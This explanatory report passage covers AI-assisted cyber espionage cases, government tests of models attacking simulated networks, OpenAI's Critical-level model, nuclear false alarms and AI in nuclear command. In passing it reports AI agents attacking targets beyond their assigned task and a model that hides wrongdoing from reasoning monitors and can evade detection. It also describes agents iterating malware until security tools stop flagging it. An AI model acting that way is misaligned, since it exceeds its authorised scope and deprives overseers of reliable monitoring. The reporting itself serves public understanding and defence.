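Cybersecurity specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Reports on computer break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Other organisations can search their records for these traces to see whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic's report included none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques it described were "all off-the-shelf things" that existing products could detect. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

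Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is good news for defenders, but it does not contradict Anthropic's main claim that a few people could now do the work of many. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done.

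Measuring the uplift from Claude would require knowing how many of the 30 organisations the group could have broken into without it. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that the model's unreliability may explain why so few attempts succeeded. That is plausible, but a human team might have done no better against the same targets. IAPS's policy memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* treats the campaign as a notable development but acknowledges that its impact is unknown.

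The link to China also rests largely on Anthropic's word. Klein cited similarities to the equipment and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and a choice of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suspected they wanted to be noticed. Another possible explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the models they could run privately.

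### More attackers in 2026

In the September 2026 report that described the five biology projects, Anthropic also said that every type of attacker it had investigated was by then working in much the same way as GTG-1002. It added that free software reproduced much of the framework the group had built for itself.

The most serious espionage case was GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 planned to attack, scouted or attacked more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and research institutes, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was particularly interested in military drones and stole the complete software kit for one drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

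GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, including to keep its malicious software hidden. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the software and, if so, revised it until they no longer did. The human operator intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Security companies have long slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to spend time making new ones. Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now be able, "at least in theory", to replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

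Anthropic found that criminals had also used Claude, including several people who appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. In another case, an attacker used a single stolen login credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Some also stole their victims' paid access to AI models and used it for further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and the activity appeared under their names.

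Other users had less money or organisation behind them. Two operators in a Chinese group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and research institutes, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". That seems fair for most of them, although the Chinese group found previously unknown flaws in security products.

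### What 832 banned accounts show

The cases that Anthropic picks out as notable are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), gives a broader view. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and uses a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what each user did.

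Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malicious software, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had entered. Those 54 were among the most worrying users, averaging a risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The score has three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could do. Guru and colleagues add the parts together. Multiplying them, as people often do when calculating risk, would have given a score of zero to a user who built working malware but had no known victim. Adding keeps such cases visible, but the score therefore measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

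The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have been getting more dangerous help, and the growth in techniques that people use after a break-in supports that reading. But Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so a change in how Anthropic investigates could alter the percentages even if attackers behaved the same way.

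These are one company's findings about its own product. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, which outsiders cannot, but usually not what they do with other companies' models or models on their own computers. It also has commercial reasons to show that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. But its admission that spies and criminals used Claude for months is unflattering, and some details, such as the model's errors, make the product look worse.

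### Whether skill still marks out a state

Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic says that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of government involvement, because AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state groups and individuals.

Data on the banned accounts give this some support. Guru and colleagues found that users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), accounting statistically for about 8% of the differences between users in that score. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. It stood out because it linked those techniques so that Claude could carry out many stages in a row.

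But this correlation is between skill and risk, not between skill and working for a state, so it does not test the claim directly. The way the accounts were chosen may also have weakened the correlation. If unskilled users were investigated in detail only when they did something dangerous, the harmless ones would be missing from the data, and skill would appear to matter less than it does.

None of the people in these cases were beginners. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. GTG-1002 was able to build a complicated framework, which Klein considered the hardest part of its operation. The cases are therefore better evidence that AI greatly extends what skilled people can do than that it makes skill unnecessary. The free frameworks may change this, since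 newcomers no longer have to build their own.

States and criminals still want different things. GTG-20006 spent several days studying a drone's vision system, while the ShinyHunters attackers went straight for customer data they could sell or use for extortion. Anthropic used GTG-20006's language, methods and targets to connect it with Russia. Investigators can still identify a state group, but an impressive attack on a target such as a power company is now weaker evidence that a hostile government ordered it. A government that overlooked this in a crisis might retaliate against the wrong country.

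### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know exactly what the model did and how often it failed. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the network, which it calls "The Last Ones", and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over.

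In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also covered a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on computers that control industrial equipment.

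| Model | Company network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine successes on the company network by chance almost one time in five. Its success on the industrial network, which no model had finished before, makes a real improvement more likely.

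The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyberattack abilities like GPT-5.5's as largely a by-product of AI's general progress in programming and working independently. If so, other developers' models will probably acquire them even without being trained for cyberattack.

AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, and measures each task's length by how long an expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The two newer models did better than that trend predicted, but the tests can no longer measure by how much, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

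### How a real network differs

AISI's simulated networks have exploitable weaknesses, and the model starts with network access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The simulations also have no security staff watching for intruders, no software to stop them, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

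Alarms could greatly reduce the chance that an attack with so many steps succeeds. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the intruder out. Even a model that never made a technical mistake would have about a 19% chance of completing all 32 steps. If the chance of detection at each step were 10%, its chance of completing them would be about 3%.

However, real attackers have some advantages that the test leaves out. They can choose the weakest of thousands of organisations, and a person can help when the model gets stuck. They also don't always need full control of a network to steal something valuable. The test's limit on computing may also understate what the models can do, because Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. GTG-1002 broke into real organisations with an earlier model and human help. AISI plans to add active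 defences to its simulations, which should show how well the models perform against them.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has published evidence about better-protected software. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the higher of its two levels for cyberattack. It had first treated a model as High, the lower level, only that February.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

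Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and showed that an attacker could use them to take control.

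This is strong evidence for the first of OpenAI's two conditions, but it comes from the developer and involves attacking a browser in a laboratory. The published results provide much less evidence about whether Astra could spend days inside a company's network while staff are looking for intruders.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In the company's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model doesn't refuse every such request, OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

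The safeguards also have to deal with attacks that no user wanted. In July 2026, AI agents being tested broke into a real company's systems without being told to. OpenAI later simulated the test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Developers watch for trouble partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal wrongdoing in that reasoning, and it could sometimes avoid detection when testers asked it to.

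### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The same AI model can help a criminal break into a program or help the program's developer fix it. To exploit a new flaw, an attacker must first find it and then work out how to use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these two abilities separately. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, and found that the version of Mythos Preview released to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

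Defenders have been finding more flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave software companies early access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits for using it. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more than that average. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in less than three weeks.

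Epoch AI points out that much of this increase may come from the money and attention companies put into the search, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. Curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so the result may also be a hopeful sign for defenders that repeated searches can leave few flaws for attackers to find, even with better models.

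Software makers have other advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and companies such as Anthropic can give them a new model before attackers get it. One repair can protect everyone who uses the program. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and can try the same attack on thousands of organisations.

The balance depends heavily on how quickly those organisations install patches, which repair flaws. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who has not installed it may be in more danger after its release than before. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install each patch and attackers take 25 to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 28, and would have to install patches within a week to get back to five. Real times vary widely, but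 the example shows why finding more flaws does not automatically make people safer. Each discovery adds another patch that someone has to test and install.

Large cloud companies can update many of their systems automatically and have staff to deal with problems. A small hospital may have neither, and it cannot risk an update that stops its equipment working. AI could help by testing patches and deciding which are most urgent. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at judging how serious a flaw was and raised fewer false alarms, which would save people time. But Epoch AI expects a large increase in successful attacks if such models become widely available before organisations learn to patch much faster.

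The problem is worst in old industrial systems. Power stations, waterworks and factories often keep control equipment for decades, and its maker may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, installing it may mean shutting down the plant. A newly found flaw helps an attacker immediately, but the owner may have to wait years to replace the equipment.

AISI's industrial simulation gives limited evidence about how much danger real industrial systems are in. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders. Real plants also have safety devices and staff who can take over by hand, and their equipment may vary greatly between sites.

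Owners who cannot patch a machine can separate it from the internet and from office computers, limit who has access, and watch for unusual commands. These measures work against both human and AI attackers, but they cost money and can make a plant harder to run, for example because engineers can no longer make repairs remotely.

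## The false missile warning of 1983

Systems that detect nuclear attacks can give false alarms even when nobody has hacked them. On 26 September 1983, long before modern AI, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was far from certain, but he correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

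The Soviet Union already had radars around its borders, but they could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon, which left leaders at most 15 minutes to respond. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) describe in *False alarm, nuclear danger* how the country tried to extend this to about 30 minutes with satellites that entered service that year. The satellites were designed to detect infrared light from a missile's hot exhaust. They viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight coming from the same direction.

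That night, the satellite on watch was in line with the Sun and a missile base in Montana. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into its sensors, and that the computer reported one launch after another as different clouds lit up. This explanation is an inference, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently assigning another satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Sunlight could not produce such a reflection at both angles at once.

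### Why Petrov doubted the computer

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview 30 years later, Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". After several reports, the warning on the screen changed from a launch to a missile strike. His instructions were to rely on what the computer showed.

Petrov believed the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, since only five missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so easily. According to Physics Today, he doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

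The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because the radars could not have seen missiles from Montana for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. The small number of missiles was better evidence, but only because Petrov knew from nuclear strategy that a first strike would probably be much larger, knowledge that no sensor could have provided. Still, a few missiles could have been an accidental launch or an attempt to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger attack.

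Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew the warning was false.

### How close it came to war

Many people credit Petrov with saving the world. The BBC reported that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear response to an attack, and that retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Earlier that month Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders also worried that a NATO exercise planned for the autumn was cover for an invasion. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, considered the false alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

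Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the system automatically sent alerts to higher command centres, which had their own procedures for checking them. If those centres had believed the alert, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig says the leadership would have launched only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

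Podvig's account is more specific than the popular story, and it makes a launch that night seem unlikely. But it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure, and a preliminary command could have alarmed the United States if American intelligence had noticed it. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which Podvig co-wrote, calls the incident "all but disastrous". The alarm may have brought the two countries closer to war while still leaving several chances to avoid it.

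### The North American alarms

American computers had produced similar alarms a few years earlier. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large number of Soviet missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president on board. Test software that simulated an attack had fed its results into the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which presents declassified documents.

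Officers checked this warning by comparing the display with the sensors. Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have helped them, because the simulated attack was as large as they would expect a real one to be. In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the satellites showed no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, though the display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines. Staff noticed discrepancies within about a minute and judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

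The headline of another National Security Archive release is less reassuring, stating that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that low tension between the two countries helped by making people sceptical from the start.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD regularly sent other command centres messages with the number of missiles it had detected, which was normally 000. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so the bomber command's screens showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted about half an hour, even though the sensors showed no attack. The fault came back three days later while NORAD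 was looking for its cause, and some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Brown warned Carter that a different malfunction might cause another false alert, but he was confident that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. Stanford professor Scott Sagan thinks officials were too easily reassured, according to the National Security Archive. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, nervous officers might have sent the bombers into the air or done something worse.

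### Why an accurate system can still be wrong most of the time

A nuclear attack is so unlikely on any given day that even a very good warning system may produce more false alarms than real warnings. For example, if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000 each day, there would be ten attacks on average in a million days. A system that detected 99% of attacks and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 days would report 9.9 of them. It would also give about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its warnings would be real.

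| Assumed system | Real warnings in a million days | False alarms in a million days | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 9.8 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold is a large improvement, but a leader who believed every warning would still be wrong about half the time.

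The result depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 each day, about 91% of the first system's warnings would be real. Leaders would therefore have good reason to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but they could also most easily act on a false one then.

Other details of a warning, such as the number of missiles, can also change the odds. If only one real attack in 100 began with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms showed that few, the chance that such a warning was real would fall from 9% to about 0.2%. Petrov reasoned roughly this way, but his estimate of 50-50 implies that he thought an attack was much more likely, or the computer more reliable, than this example assumes.

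### When two sensors make the same mistake

Adding a second sensor can help much more than improving the first. If two sensors fail independently, each with a false alarm once in 10,000 days, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. A warning from both is real about 99.9% of the time. But requiring both to detect an attack means missing about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a threat.

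Most of this benefit disappears if the sensors share even a few of their errors. If one false alarm in ten appears on both, the chance that a joint warning is real falls back to about 50%. If one in 100 does, the chance is only about 91%. Engineers may struggle to measure the rate of shared errors, because they are rare and can have causes that nobody has thought of. A second satellite looking from almost the same direction in 1983 might have seen the same reflections.

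In 1979 screens at several command centres showed the same false attack because they were all repeating the output of one computer, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. Officers discovered the error because they could also see data directly from the satellites and radars.

AI could weaken this check if a model combined infrared signals, radar tracks and intelligence reports into a single estimate of whether an attack is under way. During training, such a model learns which signals usually occur together. If a bright infrared flash usually comes with a faint radar track, the model may interpret ordinary radar noise as a track when there is a flash. An officer would then see two sensors appear to agree, even though the warning was caused by a reflection from a cloud.

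Using a separate model for each sensor would not fully solve the problem if developers trained all the models on the same simulations. The models could then have the same gaps in their training and all misread the same unfamiliar event.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), the retired American general Jack Shanahan warns that errors could spread through connected AI systems and give leaders false confidence in what they see. He also worries about AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, because leaders may not know it has influenced the information they receive.

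Designers can reduce the danger by keeping separate satellite and radar alarms alongside the merged estimate and letting officers see the original signals. Officers would need time and training to compare them, so the military would give up some of the speed it wanted from AI.

### No real attacks to learn from

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers can't train a warning model on recordings of real attacks, whereas they can train a model to recognise tumours on scans from patients with confirmed diagnoses. They can use data from missile tests and space launches, but these usually involve one rocket or a few, often from a known site. To represent a large attack, they need simulations, which reflect their own ideas of what an enemy would do. A model could detect 99% of simulated attacks and still miss a real one that used unexpected decoys or launch sites.

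There is much more data on days without an attack. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had gained more than 15 years of experience with natural events that can confuse its sensors. However, it takes a long time to confirm that false alarms are extremely rare. To be 95% confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, testers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. For a rate of one in 100,000 days, they would need about 820 years.

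Testers can replay old recordings much faster than that, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred. The satellites Petrov relied on were in their first year of service, and their designers had not expected sunlight, clouds and a satellite to line up as they did.

Better technology could also make people less prepared to question it. Petrov's distrust of a new system helped him reject its warning. An officer whose system had issued no warnings for 20 years would have had little practice at questioning them, and might assume that the next one was real even if there was only a 50% chance that it was. Nobody has shown that this happens in warning centres, though experiments have found automation bias in other kinds of work.

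Frequent false alarms can make people careless too. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and were handled with disturbing "complacency".

Some extra trust in a better system would be justified, because a warning with a 50% chance of being real deserves more attention than one with a 9% chance. Cutting false alarms tenfold would also reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by 90%, provided leaders were no more likely to act on each remaining false alarm. The whole benefit would disappear only if the rarity of false alarms made leaders ten times as likely to act on each one.

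### What better software might have done for Petrov

The 1983 alarm also supports the case for better software. The positions of the satellite and the Sun were predictable, so a program that combined them with weather data might have detected the risk of a reflection and given the alert a low reliability rating. Petrov would then have had to report a technical fault rather than decide whether a nuclear war had begun.

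Petrov was also on duty partly by luck. He said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he thought his colleagues, who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. A warning system should not depend on an unusually independent officer being on shift.

Changes to equipment and procedures can also prevent these errors. The Soviet Union added a second viewing angle, and engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. After the 1979 alarm, the United States banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. AI would be most useful where ordinary rules fail, for example in recognising complicated patterns that engineers cannot describe in advance.

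Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner by combining data from different sensors. It could also help distinguish warheads from decoys. Shanahan agrees that better early warning could make nuclear war less likely, but he thinks that greatly speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement would probably do more harm than good.

Leaders could use faster analysis to gain time for deliberation rather than to decide sooner. In 1979 it took almost six minutes to establish that the warning was false. If software could make a reliable assessment in one minute, leaders would have almost five more minutes to question it, contact the other government or wait for radar to confirm it. Missiles may arrive in half an hour, so this would be a substantial gain.

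But military planners could instead use those minutes to ask for a decision sooner, so that more of their own missiles could launch before the attack arrived. A rule against launching until radar had confirmed the attack would preserve some of the extra time. Waiting for nuclear explosions, as Podvig says the Soviet Union would have done, removes the danger of launching on a false alarm alone, but it is an option only for a country that expects both its second-strike force and someone with authority over it to survive the attack.

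## AI in the United States' nuclear command system

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five jobs of the US nuclear command system: detecting missiles, adapting war plans to events, connecting the president with advisers, delivering the president's orders and managing the nuclear forces. The system's basic design dates from the 1960s. The military is now replacing much of the analogue equipment with digital equipment, so it has to decide which of these jobs AI should help with.

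### From a warning to an order

If sensors report a launch, staff hold a series of scripted conference calls. On the first, they assess the warning. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, the president, the defense secretary and the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, join later calls. If the president orders a strike, the order goes out as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite links at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas can send it to submarines underwater.

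Two people must independently check the order and act on it. Most weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. Hays notes that the designers of these locks slowed the process to allow time for a final human check. But a missile from another continent may leave as little as 15 minutes for the whole sequence, and one from a nearby submarine only a few.

Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s, when they began processing radar data for air defence. By the 1970s, satellites could automatically detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. The current debate is about which further tasks to automate, and with what kind of software.

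### What AI does in each part

Missile warning still relies largely on fixed rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), software identifies a launch and its path from sensor data and passes the result to people to confirm. Fixed rules always give the same output for the same input, so engineers can usually trace a mistake to its cause.

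NORAD's newer Pathfinder system, reported in 2021, uses machine learning to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. These data used to stay in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner say that Pathfinder lets operators assess threats faster, though faster assessments may not be more accurate. Hays reports that researchers are also exploring AI that could tell real missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, the probable cause of the Soviet false alarm in 1983. The public does not know how much weight officers give to such tools when they judge whether an attack is under way.

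Plans for decision support are more ambitious. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". According to Hays, software could simulate how an enemy would react to each American move, or point out options that the staff had missed. There is no public evidence that such a tool would advise a president in a nuclear crisis today, and Hays says that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at critical decision points.

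Less is public about planning and targeting, because the war plans are secret. Strategic Command and other commands propose and vet targets, and the president can choose among prepared options. AI could help planners match weapons to targets. After an attack, it could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to estimate which American forces had survived, so that commanders would know which plans they could still carry out. Hays warns that targeting software might misjudge an enemy's intentions when the evidence is ambiguous.

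In communications, AI could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than people can. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing software agents to defend military networks in this way. But a new route might leave out someone who should take part in the decision, and that person would lose authority without anyone having decided to remove them.

The Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center lists communications equipment, including radio receivers and the president's conference links, among the areas where it might use AI, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Much of the survey's American material describes possible uses or ones that Saalman infers, so it is better evidence of interest than of working systems.

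The clearest use of AI is in maintenance. Saalman reports that drones collect data about the surface of B-52 bombers to help crews find damage. The agency responsible for US warheads uses AI in simulations and stockpile checks. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at national laboratories would get access to its models, partly for work on nuclear security. The Minuteman III missile's navigation system is sophisticated but does not learn or adapt.

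Cyber defence is also advancing. An AI system that finds security flaws before an enemy does would be useful even if it had no connection with launch decisions. However, if defensive software has permission to disconnect computers, then during an attack it might mistake unusual but genuine traffic for an intrusion and cut off a warning or an order. The military has not made public how much freedom it gives such software.

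### How far integration has gone

Experts give very different accounts of how actively the Pentagon is pursuing nuclear uses of AI. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that at the Pentagon these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear projects, such as cyber defence, continued. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems.

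Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). Mishra and Reiner see that testimony as part of a marked change since 2018, when the government's main review of nuclear policy did not mention AI.

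People disagree partly because it is hard to say where the nuclear command system begins and ends. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of its systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. One can argue that AI integration is well under way if a program that predicts when an antenna will fail counts, but that it has hardly begun if only software that shapes the president's choices does.

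Public evidence suggests that AI already does supporting work in the US nuclear command system, and Strategic Command openly wants more of it. No public evidence shows that AI can order a launch. SIPRI (2024) notes that technical and logistical problems may slow adoption further. But giving adoption a low priority does not rule it out, and the Pentagon could change its priorities without announcing it.

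### Russia's Perimeter and what is known of China

In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that automated part of its nuclear command without modern AI. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. The system is often called the "Dead Hand" in the West.

The best-known accounts come from former Soviet officers, some of whom spoke to the journalist David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand*. By these accounts, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it found both, a small crew in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

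Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic, since the crew could still refuse. It may even have made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning and could wait to see whether anything exploded. But the crew would have had to decide whether to launch a strike that could kill millions, with almost no information. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but it is not publicly known whether Russia has since added AI to it.

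China's command appears to be highly centralised. Saalman cites a study which found that nuclear orders would most likely pass directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint commands that run conventional operations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone else, including a machine. That is plausible for the order itself, but a leader who keeps the final decision may still depend on AI for the information behind it.

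China is building radars and satellites for early warning, and AI could help sort the data they collect. Saalman reports that a state missile company began work in 2015 on using machine learning to combine data from several radars. It is unclear how much of this research has reached the nuclear forces, and Chinese specialists disagree about whether it should. Some expect better warning to prevent misjudgements. One, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace, worries that officials will doubt an opaque system's conclusions in an emergency, just when they need to rely on it.

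### The argument that integration is hazardous

The main argument against putting AI into nuclear command has five premises:

1. An AI system can be wrong in ways that its users cannot see.
2. People tend to defer to such systems, especially under pressure.
3. Faster systems leave leaders less time to reflect.
4. Rival countries' systems can react to each other in ways that nobody predicted.
5. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike.

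It concludes that AI would make an irreversible mistake more likely. How strong the premises are depends on whether the AI only advises people or can launch weapons itself.

| Premise | AI that advises | AI that can launch | Does the type of AI matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors | Applies | Applies | Yes, a great deal |
| Deference | Applies | No one is left to defer | Somewhat |
| Less reflection | Depends on how leaders use the time | Applies fully | Very little |
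| Unpredictable interaction | Applies through the people who act on the advice | Applies directly | Yes |
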